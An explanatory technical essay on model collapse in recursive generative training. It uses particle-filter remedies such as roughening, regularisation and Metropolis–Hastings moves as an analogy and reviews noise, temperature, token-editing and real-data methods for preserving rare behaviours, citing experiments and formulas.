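Every experiment with a gain used something besides a right-or-wrong reward on the model's own attempts. Written solutions and teacher solutions add examples the model might never have sampled, which is closer to immigration than to weighting. Partial credit works like the lines in rare-event splitting, because it rewards progress before the first complete success. In Wang and colleagues' run, more than a third of the groups of 16 attempts at writing or repairing a specification contained no complete success, but partial credit still separated better attempts from worse ones in 88% of those groups.

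Wang and colleagues did not test whether partial credit caused the wider coverage. Their starting model was also still improving with more attempts. Its deficit shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so it might have solved some of the 33 problems with even more attempts.

Scoring outputs from outside does not guarantee wider coverage either. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model on its own outputs, using only a score for how closely each token matched a larger model's predictions. One specification template, which often failed to compile, rose from 12.5% of the smaller model's outputs to 58.8%, although the larger model used it only 9.5% of the time. On the easier problems of an outside benchmark, the success rate with one attempt rose from 39.8% to 44.7%, but the rate within four attempts fell from 75.9% to 63.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute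 the collapse partly to a biased estimate of the difference between the two models, so the weights themselves pushed the smaller model towards the wrong target.

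## How particle filters restore variety

Rejuvenation moves the duplicate particles left by resampling so that they differ again. The difficulty is moving them without distorting the distribution they represent.

Suppose the crooked compass can fit its bracket in two positions. Its error is close to 0° in the usual position and close to 20° in the other. Given all the bearings so far, the usual position has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Within each position, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°. This two-peaked distribution is the target, and each peak is a mode. A filter with 1,000 particles should keep about ten of them near 20°, which is so few that resampling could lose them all.

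### Roughening

Gordon and colleagues call their jitter roughening. After resampling, they add an independent random amount to every coordinate of every particle. The amount follows a bell curve with standard deviation

σ = K × E × N^(−1/d),

where E is the distance between the largest and smallest values of that coordinate, d is the number of coordinates and K is a constant that the user sets. If the N particles stood on a regular grid, neighbours would be about E × N^(−1/d) apart, so K expresses the jitter as a fraction of the grid spacing. The boat has four coordinates, two for position and two for velocity. A grid of 4,000 particles then has only about eight points along each, and with K = 0.2 the jitter is 2.5% of the range. Choosing K is a compromise, because a large value blurs the distribution and a small one leaves tight clusters around the original values.

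Gordon and colleagues combined roughening with prior editing. After jittering a particle, the filter advances it one step and compares the bearing it predicts with the measured one. If the two differ by more than six standard deviations of the measurement error, the filter discards the particle and draws a replacement. The number of rejections rose to about 100,000 in a single step as the target passed the observer, compared with between about 10 and 100 per step on the rest of the track. They call both methods "somewhat ad hoc".

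The size of the jitter depends only on the surviving particles. If every particle near 20° has disappeared, E covers only the angles around 0°. If only one value is left, E is zero and roughening adds no jitter.

### Regularised filters

A regularised filter replaces each particle with a small bell curve and draws the next set from the weighted sum of these curves. In practice, it picks a particle according to its weight and adds noise, so no two particles are identical. Musso, Oudjane and Le Gland (2001), in *Improving Regularised Particle Filters*, developed this approach. A common rule makes the variance of the noise α times the variance of the particles, where

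α = (4/(N(d + 2)))^(2/(d + 4)).

This amount of smoothing is best if the correct distribution is a bell curve. For one unknown quantity and 1,000 particles, α is about 0.07.

The rule is designed for a single round, but the noise accumulates when the filter applies the rule in every round. In *A critical analysis of resampling strategies for the regularized particle filter*, Carmier, Kyrgyzov and Cournède (2017) worked out the effect when the filter estimates a fixed quantity. Each observation reduces the variance of the estimate, and the noise then multiplies it by 1 + α. If the observation error has variance R, the correct variance after n observations is roughly R/n. The filter's variance is close to this at first, but as the distribution narrows, each observation removes a smaller share of the variance while the noise adds the same share. The two effects cancel when the variance reaches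 αR.

With 1,000 particles, the filter's precision therefore never exceeds what it should be after 14 observations, however many the filter receives. With 10,000 particles, the limit is only about 35 observations. The estimate also comes to depend mostly on recent data. After 100 observations, the first counts about a thousandth as much as the last. Carmier and colleagues found the same levelling-off in simulations, including one of a nonlinear population model.

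Discounting old data is useful when the quantity being estimated changes. *Practical Bayesian Tomography* (Granade, Combes and Cory, 2016) tracks the changing state of a quantum system by perturbing the particles with noise that represents the system's physical drift and diffusion. In *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues, 2026), the transmission rate in a simulated epidemic changed without warning, and the filter relearned it from later data. Such noise is part of the model, like the wind that pushes the boat. But the compass angle is fixed, so adding noise to it makes the filter estimate a changing quantity instead.

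Even so, adding noise can be better than adding none. When Carmier and colleagues started a filter three standard deviations from the observed value, the version without noise almost always failed to estimate the variance correctly, and often only one particle survived. The regularised version still worked. They also found ways to avoid the permanent excess of variance. One is to make α shrink in proportion to 1/n. Another is to resample, and so add noise, only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, even one as high as 90% of N. If the quantity being estimated is fixed, the gaps between resamplings then grow exponentially. Resampling at regular intervals is less effective. Doing it every tenth round lowers the floor on the variance about tenfold but does not remove it.

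### Shrinking before adding noise

*Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for State and Parameter Estimation in Abruptly Changing Environments* also warns that noise can make the distribution of a parameter too diffuse, and this 2015 paper describes a filter by Liu and West as an improvement. Liu and West (2001), in *Combined Parameter and State Estimation in Simulation-Based Filtering*, compensate for the noise in advance by pulling the particles together. If the particles have mean m and variance V, each particle x becomes

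x′ = ax + (1 − a)m + noise, where a = √(1 − h²) and the noise has variance h²V.

The new mean is am + (1 − a)m = m. Pulling the particles towards the mean reduces their variance to a²V = (1 − h²)V, and the noise adds h²V, which brings the total back to V.

Suppose h is 0.1 and no new observations arrive. Plain noise multiplies the variance by 1.01 each round, and by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, over 100 rounds. With shrinkage, a is about 0.995 and the variance does not grow. Carmier and colleagues confirm that a regularised filter with this correction agrees with the exact solution in the bell-curve case with many particles.

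The mean and variance completely describe a bell curve, but not other distributions. The compass target has a mean of 0.2° and a variance of about 5. If the filter starts with the right number of particles in both modes and applies 100 rounds of shrinkage with h = 0.1, the centre of the smaller mode moves from 20° to about 12°, and the standard deviation within each mode grows from 1° to 1.9°. The overall mean and variance are still exactly right, but almost no particles remain near 20°. The smaller group now sits at an angle that the bearings practically rule out, so new bearings would probably eliminate it.

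If the smaller mode was already empty, shrinkage preserves the mean and variance of the remaining particles, about 0° and 1. These values are wrong, and the formula cannot correct them.

### Moves that leave the target unchanged

Another approach is to accept or reject each move according to the target itself. It comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a distribution by making a long chain of random changes. Gilks and Berzuini (2001) explain in *Following a moving target* that MCMC alone is too slow when every observation creates a new target, while particle filters tend to degenerate as the targets change. Their resample-move method therefore combines the two, with each particle taking one or more MCMC steps after resampling.

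The usual step follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule, where π is the density of the target:

1. From the current value x, propose a new value x′, drawn from a distribution q(x′ | x).
2. Compute the ratio r = π(x′)q(x | x′) / (π(x)q(x′ | x)).
3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, r). Otherwise stay at x.

If a proposal from x to x′ is as likely as one from x′ to x, the q terms cancel. The particle then always moves if the proposed value is more probable than its current one, and moves half of the time if the proposed value is half as probable.

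Any constant factor in π also cancels, because π appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the boat's track is known, the density of a compass angle is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of all the bearings so far, given that angle. To turn this product into a true density, we would have to divide it by its total over all possible angles. The Metropolis–Hastings rule avoids computing this total, which is often very hard in larger problems.

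The rule has a property called invariance: if the particles already follow the target, they still follow it after the step. Writing K(x′ | x) for the probability density of ending at x′ after starting from x,

∫ π(x)K(x′ | x) dx = π(x′).

This holds because, on average, equal numbers of particles move in each direction between any two values. Suppose one angle is three times as probable as another, and proposals in both directions are equally likely. The first angle has three times as many particles, but a proposed move from the first to the second is accepted only a third of the time, while a move from the second to the first is always accepted, so the two flows are equal. With plain jitter, every particle moves regardless of the target distribution, so more particles leave crowded regions than enter them and the distribution spreads out.

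The filter resamples before it moves the particles, because resampling after the move would turn some of the newly distinct particles back into copies.

If the particles do not yet follow the target distribution, an invariant step cannot move their distribution further from it, but may bring it closer only very slowly.

### Finding an empty mode

Suppose all 1,000 particles are now near 0°. The proposal determines whether a Metropolis–Hastings step can repopulate the mode at 20°. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas compare three step sizes on a bell curve with a variance of one, the same shape as the main mode here. Steps with a variance of 2.4 explore the curve well. Steps with a variance of 0.024 explore it poorly, and the acceptance rule rejects most steps with a variance of 240.

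The table shows these steps applied to the compass, with one attempted move per particle in each round. It also includes two global proposals, which ignore the particle's current angle. One draws any angle on the circle with equal probability. The other chooses between the two bracket positions with equal probability and draws an angle from the bell curve for that position.

| Proposal | Accepted near 0° | Average wait until a particle reaches the mode at 20° |
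|---|---|---|
| Step with variance 0.024 | 95% | More than 10²⁰ rounds |
| Step with variance 2.4 | 58% | Trillions of rounds |
| Step with variance 240 | 8% | About two rounds |
| Any angle on the circle | 1% | About six rounds |
| Either bracket position | 50% | One round |

The step that explores the main mode best almost never finds the other mode, because the angles between them have so little probability that the rule rejects nearly every attempt to cross. A filter that uses this step could therefore hold 1,000 distinct particles, with an excellent spread around 0°, and no sign that the other mode is missing.

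The proposal that draws any angle on the circle succeeds without information about where the missing mode is, because the target density is high at 20° even when no particle is there. That density comes from the prior and the recorded bearings, which resampling does not affect.

The acceptance rule also restores the mode to its proper size. The bracket proposal gives the two positions equally often, although the one near 0° is 99 times as probable as the one near 20°. Half of the particles at each position therefore receive a proposal to move to the other. The rule accepts every move from 20° to 0°, but only one in 99 from 0° to 20°. The expected number of particles near 20° is 5 after one round, 7.5 after two and 8.8 after three, and it approaches ten. Later resampling may empty the mode again, but further moves will refill it.

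Wide jumps work here because the compass angle is a single number. A filter that proposed a position, a velocity and an angle together would have to change five coordinates at once. If its jumps were as wide in each coordinate as those in the third row, it would accept only about one proposal in 80,000, even if the main mode were bell-shaped. In larger problems, the designer usually needs some idea of where to look.

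### Why lost histories stay lost

Changing each particle's estimate of the boat's current position does not fix path degeneracy, the loss of distinct histories. Metropolis–Hastings steps can give 1,000 particles 1,000 different current positions, but if they all descend from one particle an hour ago, their tracks are still identical up to that point.

To restore variety in the histories, the filter would have to propose new past positions and test them against the old bearings. Revising the whole track takes more computation as the track grows, so many implementations revise only a fixed number of recent steps, and older positions keep their shared ancestry. An MCMC step can restore variety only in the quantities it changes, although Gilks and Berzuini present their technique as free from the progressive degeneration of earlier filters.

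The same extra computation is needed for the compass angle, even if the boat's track is known. An ordinary filter processes each bearing once, so 1,000 bearings take 1,000 calculations per particle. A Metropolis–Hastings step after the t-th bearing has to test the proposed angle against all t bearings so far. Running this step after each of the 1,000 bearings takes about 500,000 calculations per particle.

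A few running totals, called sufficient statistics, can sometimes replace the full record. If the track is known and the compass errors follow a bell curve, the filter needs only the number of bearings and the average difference between the measured and true directions. But when the track is unknown, each particle must calculate the true directions from its own version of the track. Particles with a shared history then have nearly the same totals. The filter can draw a different angle for each particle, but all the angles will reflect the same errors in that history. In *Online state and parameter estimation in Dynamic Generalised Linear Models*, Vieira and Wilkinson (2016) tested methods based on sufficient statistics on several real datasets. They report reasonable parameter estimates compared with a slower, exact method, but claim only that these methods delay impoverishment.

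### A test for remedies in model training

Roughening uses the range of the surviving particles, and shrinkage uses their mean and variance. These statistics contain no information about a mode that has lost all its particles. Metropolis–Hastings can restore such a mode because it uses the target density, which doesn't depend on the particles. The same distinction applies to remedies for recursive training, which may use the distribution they are supposed to restore or only what is left of it.

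A language model can compute the probability of any text it might write, so a developer could run Metropolis–Hastings with the current model as the target. This would preserve the current model's distribution, including any loss of rare behaviours. If the model writes a proof by contradiction once in a billion outputs, Metropolis–Hastings would leave that frequency unchanged. Random changes to synthetic text carry no information about the original frequency either. A saved copy of the first model could provide the original frequency, to the extent that the first model learned it correctly.

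## Whether perturbing training data brings rare behaviours back

Suppose a developer replaces 1% of each generation's training samples with random draws from a list of 1,000 categories, all equally likely. A category with frequency p then has an expected frequency in the next generation of

0.99p + 0.01 × 1/1,000.

This moves every category towards 0.1%, whatever its original frequency, and closes 1% of the gap per generation.

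| Frequency at the start | After 1 generation | After 69 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (already lost) | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.099% |
| 0.01% | 0.0109% | 0.055% | 0.099% |
| 2% | 1.981% | 1.05% | 0.11% |

The noise brings a lost category back, but at a frequency unrelated to the original. On average, a behaviour that began at 0.01% ends up at 0.1%, ten times too common, and one that began at 2% also ends up at 0.1%, twenty times too rare. Entropy is highest when all categories are equally common, so a developer who tracked only entropy could mistake this shift for an improvement. A learner that adds one imaginary example of every type has the same fault, but with noise the developer chooses how strong the effect is.

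The 0.1% is also only an average. In a sample of 10,000, the noise supplies 100 random draws, so a given missing category returns about once in ten generations, usually as a single copy that drift soon removes. In the long run, a plain copier's sample is missing more than 400 of the 1,000 categories at any given time.

With text, nobody has a list of categories to draw from. Replacing words with random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token phrase about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. Practical methods therefore add noise to existing outputs or to probabilities the model already assigns, so what they can bring back depends on what has survived.

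### More bags, fewer typical bags

Noise can make a rare class larger while removing its most typical members. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports this effect in experiments run mainly to test a forecasting method. The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and accessories. T-shirts were the common class, and bags were the rare one, making up 20% of the mixture.

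In each of six rounds, a new generator trained on 128 images, some of them real and the rest from the previous generator. The rare region contains every image that a fixed classifier labels as a bag. Its core contains only those with a bag score at least as high as the median real bag's, so it includes about half of all real bags. A run counts as a core failure if the final generator produces core images less than half as often as they occur in the original mixture.

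The generator represents each image by eight numbers, called its latent code. In the noisy runs, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to each number in every synthetic image's code, with a standard deviation 0.75 times that of the number itself. They then turned the altered codes back into images.

| Real images among the 128 | Noise | Runs with core failure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 42.2% | 32.6–53.3% |
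| 72 | None | 8.9% | 5.9–13.3% |
| 72 | 0.75 | 35.4% | 24.8–45.9% |
| 112 | 0.75 | 7.8% | 4.7–12.3% |

With 72 real images, the noise roughly quadrupled the failure rate, nearly as much damage as removing 64 of those images. With noise, 112 real images gave about the same failure rate as 72 without it.

The average share of core images fell to 57.4% of its original value with noise and 81.9% without. The classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, so a developer who counted only bags would have seen nothing wrong. The images also became less realistic overall. Their Fréchet distance, which measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, was 20.5 with noise and 12.3 without.

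Zhang and colleagues explain the two opposite changes by counting what enters and leaves each set:

change in a set's share = share that noise moves in − share that noise moves out.

T-shirts greatly outnumber bags, so noise can add more bags than it removes even if the classifier takes only a small fraction of the altered T-shirts for bags. With 72 real images, the noise raised the share of bags among the 56 synthetic images from 21.8% to 24.0% in an average round. But the core is small, and most random changes to a typical bag make it less typical. Between 67% and 76% of the core images left the core in each round and few others entered it, so its share of the synthetic images fell from 6.5% to 2.8%, or from about 3.6 images to 1.6.

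The experiment covers one pair of classes, one proportion of bags and one level of noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 next, and weaker noise may do less harm.

### Why equal amounts of noise can have opposite effects

Noise can also protect a rare mode. Zhang and colleagues ran simpler experiments with points on a plane, where a vertical line separates a common cluster from a rare one. Each cluster's centre is 1.5 units from the line, and the core is a circle around the rare cluster's centre.

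They compared two ways of adding noise. One moves every synthetic point, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in each direction. The other moves only a quarter of the points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The average variance is the same, because a quarter of 1.8² equals 0.9².

Noise with standard deviation σ moves a point at distance d from the line to the other side with probability Q(d/σ), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. If the noise affects only a quarter of the points, the probability for a randomly chosen point at that distance is Q(d/σ)/4.

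| Distance from the line | Crosses if every point moves | Crosses if a quarter move twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.9% | 9.8% |
| 1.46 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 1.2% |

Giving every point a small push works better close to the line, where a small push is enough. Far from the line, small pushes almost never succeed, so it is better to give a few points a large push. Zhang and colleagues prove that the better method changes at exactly one distance. The ratio of the probability of success with small pushes to that with large pushes is four at the line and falls steadily towards zero, so it equals one only once.

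All ten kinds of generative model tested showed this reversal in a single round. Moving every point sent more points across the line than moving only a quarter of them when the centres were 1.5 units from the line, but fewer when the centres were three units away.

Over six rounds, the policy that carried more points across also protected the core better. The clusters were close together, 40 of the 128 points were real, and the rare cluster held 5% of the original data. A diffusion model lost the core in 26% of runs when every point was moved and in 52% when a quarter were. Weaker noise gave less protection. With every point moved but a standard deviation of only 0.675, the model lost the core in 44% of runs.

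When the clusters were far apart, most of the neural models lost the core in more than 98% of runs under both policies. The reversal also appeared over six rounds in two learners with lower failure rates, an autoregressive model (which generates one coordinate after another) and a kernel density estimator (which places a small bell curve on each training point). Both failed about 15 percentage points less often when only a quarter of the points moved.

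The results on the plane and the pictures probably differ because typical rare examples are defined differently. On the plane, any point inside the core counts as typical, including a common point that noise has moved there. A distorted T-shirt that passes for a bag seldom looks like a typical bag. The experiments also differ in the proportion of rare examples and the type of noise, so this explanation remains untested.

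The right choice of noise depends on how far the rare outputs lie from the common ones. A developer who has already lost the rare outputs may not be able to measure that distance.

### Training on high-temperature samples

Raising the sampling temperature adds noise that depends on the model's own probabilities. A temperature of 1.5 raises each probability to the power 2/3 and then renormalises, so the rarer of two outputs goes from 0.1% to about 1%. A probability of one in a billion rises to one in a million, but a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

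Dreaming Learning uses this effect during training. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, added a second term to the usual training loss:

total loss = loss on the data + α × loss on the model's own high-temperature samples.

The second term trains the model towards a flatter version of its own predictions. This counteracts the sharpening that comes from generating the next training set at a low temperature. In a plain copier with unlimited samples, a round at a temperature of 1.43 would undo a round at 0.7, because the two powers multiply to one. Dreaming Learning applies the correction only partially, and the user must choose both the temperature and α.

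Benati and colleagues first tested the method on a ten-state Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states. They started with 20,000 real steps and in each generation added 5,000 synthetic ones sampled at a temperature of 0.7. A small network learned the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the researchers recorded these probabilities after every generation.

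At low temperatures, each state's most likely successor becomes even more likely, until the process follows a fixed cycle. The largest eigenvalue of the transition table is always one, and the size of the second largest shows how far this has gone. The closer it is to one, the longer the starting state affects the chain. In a fixed cycle of two or more states, it equals one. But if every entry in a table of n states is at least c, every eigenvalue except the largest has size at most 1 − nc. With ten states and a minimum probability of 2%, that limit is 0.8. Training on flattened samples is meant to keep every entry above such a minimum.

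In runs of 5,000 generations with ten random seeds, the eigenvalues of the ordinary model moved towards one, even though all earlier data stayed in the training set. With a dreaming temperature of 1.5 and α = 0.8, the eigenvalues stayed almost constant, and the error in how often the chain visited each state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was more than 100 times smaller. But the eigenvalues settled below their true values, so the model moved among the states more freely than the original process. The noise stopped the collapse but introduced a bias, as it did in the calculation with 1,000 categories.

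In the second test, Benati and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of language model, on three novels by Agatha Christie and Anthony Trollope. Without dreaming, its loss on other books rose by 0.0087 per generation when they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, but by 0.000096 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1 therefore removed about 99% of the increase. With dreaming, the loss stayed flat at both temperatures. Dreaming also gave a lower loss at generation zero, before any recursive training, so some of its benefit was probably ordinary protection against overfitting.

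The results were weaker for GPT-2. Benati and colleagues trained it from scratch on web pages, fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text and then ran 15 generations at a sampling temperature of 0.8. Averaged over five seeds, its perplexity on real Wikipedia text reached about 1,960 without dreaming and 980 with it. Dreaming halved the perplexity, but the model had still collapsed, since a perplexity of 980 is equivalent to guessing among 980 equally likely tokens. They tried only a few combinations of temperature and α at this scale because a full search would have required 88 complete runs, so better settings may exist.

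Raising the sampling temperature too far also makes the output worse. *EPSVec* (2026), which presents a method for generating private synthetic data, includes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote film reviews at different temperatures. Raising the temperature at first brought the reviews closer to real ones in coverage and style, but at high temperatures the model wrote content that did not belong in film reviews. The test covered only a single generation. Finding the best temperature also required comparison with real reviews, so a developer without real data could not find it this way.

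### Boosting low-ranked tokens

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found that a higher temperature made generated questions look more varied but did not reliably make them more useful for training. They boost tokens according to rank instead. If q is a token's probability and r is its rank, with r = 1 for the likeliest token, its new probability is proportional to

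q × r^α.

With α = 0.75, the value they use, the second-ranked token gets a boost of 1.7, the hundredth a boost of 32 and the ten-thousandth a boost of 1,000.

The boost raises the probability of obscure tokens far more than that of plausible alternatives. Suppose recursive training has reduced the probability of a good second choice from 10% to 0.1%, and the first choice now has the remaining 99.9%. The second choice still ranks second, so the boost raises it only to about 0.17%, whereas a temperature of 1.5 would raise it to about 1%. Now suppose the first choice has 99.99%, and tokens ranked 10,000th or lower share the rest. The boost gives those tokens at least 9% of the draws, although nearly all of those tokens may be wrong in that context.

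The rank boost is one part of a longer procedure called KITE, which prepares questions for training a chatbot:

1. Test the current model and estimate which skills it lacks.
2. Have the model write 2,000 questions about those skills, with the rank boost switched on.
3. Sample ten answers to each question and keep 500 questions on which the answers disagree moderately.
4. Have a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, check or correct the answers.
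5. Train the original base model on all the checked data so far, including the initial human data.

After five iterations, this procedure gave the highest average score of any method tested on each of five models, between 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points above training on the human data alone. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, performance rose for nine generations, by smaller and smaller amounts. Luo and colleagues point out that keeping the human data already limits how far accuracy can fall in such a loop, so these results do not show that noise prevents collapse.

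The rank boost contributed little to the gain. On Llama-3-8B, the full procedure averaged 45.2% over four benchmarks, and 44.9% without the boost. For comparison, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 0.6 points on the individual benchmarks. Leaving out the search for weak skills lowered the average to 43.2%. The rank boost made the smallest difference of the six parts that were removed or altered.

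A test on Wikipedia text looks more favourable. With high-temperature sampling, perplexity on real text rose in every generation without KITE but stayed stable over five generations with it. The texts generated with KITE also covered a wider range of perplexities, closer to that of human writing. KITE still selected moderately uncertain examples in this test, so the results do not separate the effect of the boost from that of selection.

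### What the theorem about noise covers

Luo and colleagues support the rank boost with a theorem about linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y from d features. The features follow a bell-curve distribution. If the model trains on T examples, its expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise in y, is

σ²/(T − d − 1) × tr(Σ★Σ⁻¹).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in y, Σ★ is the covariance of the real features, and Σ is the covariance of the features in the training set. If the features are uncorrelated in both, the last factor is the sum of each feature's real variance divided by its training variance.

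Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 in the real data, and recursive training has reduced the variance of the second to 0.01. The sum of the reciprocals of the variances rises from 2 to 1 + 100 = 101. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1 to both features reduces the sum to 1/1.1 + 1/0.11, or about 10. If a feature's variance keeps shrinking towards zero, the error grows without limit, but adding any fixed amount of noise keeps it bounded.

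As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the proof does not transfer directly to the method, because the theorem adds Gaussian noise to the features, while the method changes the ranks of tokens. A larger obstacle for recursive training is the theorem's assumption that every training example has a correct label, apart from ordinary random error, even when noise has given it unusual features. KITE comes close to meeting this assumption, because GPT-5-mini checks the answer to every question, however odd. But when a model trains on perturbed text, it learns to imitate the text itself, and nothing corrects that text.

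The theorem also sets no upper limit on noise. The training variance appears only in the denominator, so more noise always reduces the error. This makes sense for regression, where widely spread inputs make a straight line easier to fit. But a generative model has to reproduce the spread of its training data, so either too much or too little noise gives its outputs the wrong spread.

### Editing only the predictable tokens

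Another approach keeps human text and changes only small parts of it. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, called token-level editing, or ToEdit. A language model computes the probability of each token in a human text given the tokens before it. If that probability is at least 99%, the method resamples the token from the model's eight most likely candidates. All other tokens, including every unlikely one, stay as the human wrote them.

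In one collection of instructions, the method should change no more than about one token in 800 on average. 12.5% of the tokens passed the 99% threshold, and redrawing one of those returns the same token at least 99% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also tried editing the improbable tokens. A model trained on biomedical text averaged 38.7 on five tests when they edited tokens with a probability above 99%, and 35.7 when they edited those below 10%. The improbable tokens evidently carried information that the model's own predictions could not replace.

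They support the method with a theorem, again for linear regression. If each generation trains only on the previous one's outputs, the error after n generations is

n × σ²d/(T − d − 1).

With editing, the error never exceeds 2σ²d/(T − d − 1), however many generations there are. The proof assumes that no example changes more than once, so the errors from editing cannot build up. Leaving the data alone would give half this bound, so the theorem limits the harm editing can do but does not show a benefit. The protection comes from the original data that stay in the set.

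Evidence of any benefit has to come from the experiments, where the gains were mostly small. A one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch improved from 32.75 to 33.11, averaged over eight tasks. A similar model averaged 40.9 after further training on edited biomedical text, compared with 38.8 after training on the unedited text. The only test of repeated editing covered two rounds, over which the average score on five tasks rose from 69.0 to 69.4.

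Luo and colleagues later compared ToEdit with KITE over five iterations. They used ToEdit to diversify model-generated data, which they added to a fixed set of human data. On all five models, the average score was within 0.3 points of the score from training on the human data alone, so light editing did no visible harm but brought almost no improvement.

Editing can preserve a rare behaviour only if the text still contains it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold would add more randomness to data that have already collapsed, but they describe this scenario as theoretical and did not test it.

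### Variety, quality and the rare outputs themselves

*Context Collapse* (2026) lists kinds of collapse including the loss of real tail data and the appearance of invented data. A perturbation can fix the first while causing the second, so the table has separate verdicts for variety, average quality and rare outputs.

| Method | Variety | Average quality | Particular rare outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
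| Uniform random draws | Prevents permanent loss, but can overshoot the original | Depends on whether random outputs make sense | Return at the wrong frequencies |
| Latent noise on Fashion-MNIST | Share of bags stays above 20% | Falls | Typical bags become rarer |
| Dreaming Learning | Stable but too high in the Markov chain | Stable in the LSTM, falls more slowly in GPT-2 | Not measured separately |
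| Rank boost in KITE | Wider range of text, with selection | Gains about 0.3 points | Not measured |
| ToEdit | Mostly that of the source text | Unchanged or slightly better | Kept if the source text has them |

KITE came closest to a useful test of rare abilities. Before developing it, Luo and colleagues measured separate skills in a model trained on accumulated synthetic data. On school maths problems, the model had improved at some of its strong skills, such as questions about money, and become worse at weak ones, such as algebra. They designed KITE to reverse this pattern but left retesting the separate skills to future work, so KITE's higher average scores do not show whether the weak skills recovered.

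Selecting unusual texts from a synthetic corpus does not solve the problem if the corpus contains few of the rare kinds of text found in human writing. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on Cosmopedia, a large collection of model-written texts. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 1,606, compared with 187 for a model trained on human text. They then tried several ways of selecting part of the collection, including one that favoured texts with word patterns typical of human writing. The best selection still gave a perplexity of 738.

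A model forced to write improbable texts may produce noise as well as valuable rare examples. Zhu and colleagues note that both lie in the tail and are hard to tell apart automatically. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 unusual texts, of which ten show a lost behaviour correctly and the rest are failures. A checker that accepts all ten good texts and wrongly accepts 1% of the failures would let through about 100 failures, or ten for every good text.

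In boat tracking, the next bearing provides this check. For mathematics or code, a program can often test the answers. For other rare behaviours, the developer may need human readers. Even a perfect checker would only remove the failures, and the developer could not use it to determine whether the behaviour should appear once in a thousand outputs or once in a million.

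## Real data, retained data and saved models

Unlike random noise, fresh real data contain the original behaviours at roughly their original frequencies. Stored real data and models saved from early generations preserve some of this information.

### What a few real examples preserve

Gilestro adds m real examples to the n synthetic ones in every generation and trains a plain copier on the pool. Diversity, the chance H that two random outputs differ, then settles at

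H = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²),

where H* is the diversity of the real data. If m is small compared with n, this is close to H* × 2m/(2m + 1). One real example per generation preserves two-thirds of the original diversity, and ten preserve 95%. The figure for ten is almost the same whether n is 200 or two million.

To see why n drops out, follow two outputs back through the generations, as in a particle filter's family tree. In each generation they share a parent with probability of about 1/n, and then they match. At least one of them comes from a fresh real example with probability of about 2m/n. If that happens first, the two lines have separate origins, and the outputs differ as often as two real examples do. It happens first with probability

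(2m/n) ÷ (2m/n + 1/n) = 2m/(2m + 1).

A larger synthetic sample makes both events rarer in the same proportion. Conservation biologists use the same arithmetic for their rule of thumb that one migrant per generation keeps a small population from losing too much variety. Jangjoo and colleagues' long-run formula also includes the number of outside samples but not the number of synthetic ones.

A larger synthetic sample does make diversity approach this level more slowly. With ten real examples per generation, the remaining gap halves in about seven generations if n is 200, and in about 330 if n is 10,000.

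Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves a more general result for loops in which each training example comes from the original source with probability a, and otherwise from the previous generation. If a is zero, the distribution collapses onto a single random point. If a is positive, however small, the distribution never settles, but its long-run average is the original distribution. Borkar calls this outcome "degeneration" because any one generation's outputs represent the source less accurately than a real sample would.

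### The budget for one rare behaviour

A correct average frequency is of little use if the behaviour is usually missing. In the long run, the frequency of a behaviour with true probability p has variance p(1 − p)/(2m + 1), which follows from the same formula. The table applies this to a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000, assuming synthetic examples far outnumber real ones.

| Real examples per generation, m | Diversity preserved | Generations in which the real batch lacks the behaviour | Typical error in its frequency |
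|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99.9% | 22 times p |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 90% | 2.2 times p |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 37% | 0.7 times p |
| 30,000 | 99.998% | 5% | 0.4 times p |
| 500,000 | Over 99.999% | Almost none | 0.1 times p |

Ten real examples are enough to maintain overall diversity but barely help to preserve this behaviour. When they are combined with 10,000 synthetic examples, the behaviour is absent from about 99% of training sets and appears dozens of times in most of the others. Even with 10,000 real examples, which include the behaviour once on average, it is still absent from the real data in 37% of generations.

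A behaviour missing from one batch of real data may still survive, because the synthetic examples may include copies from earlier batches. But when a batch contains a single real copy, that copy has up to a 37% chance of leaving no copy in the next synthetic sample. Gilestro therefore treats 1/p real examples per generation as a minimum, where p is the frequency of the rarest behaviour worth keeping. Keeping that frequency accurate to about 10% takes 50 times as many examples.

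A developer who knows which behaviours are at risk can use a smaller budget. In Gilestro's simulation of 1,000 items in ten topics, about half of one topic's rare items survived when the whole budget went to that topic, compared with 7% when the same budget covered all ten. Such a developer could also include a fixed number of real examples of a chosen behaviour in every batch. Their share of the batch should match the behaviour's true frequency, or the model will learn the wrong frequency.

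### When the share matters after all

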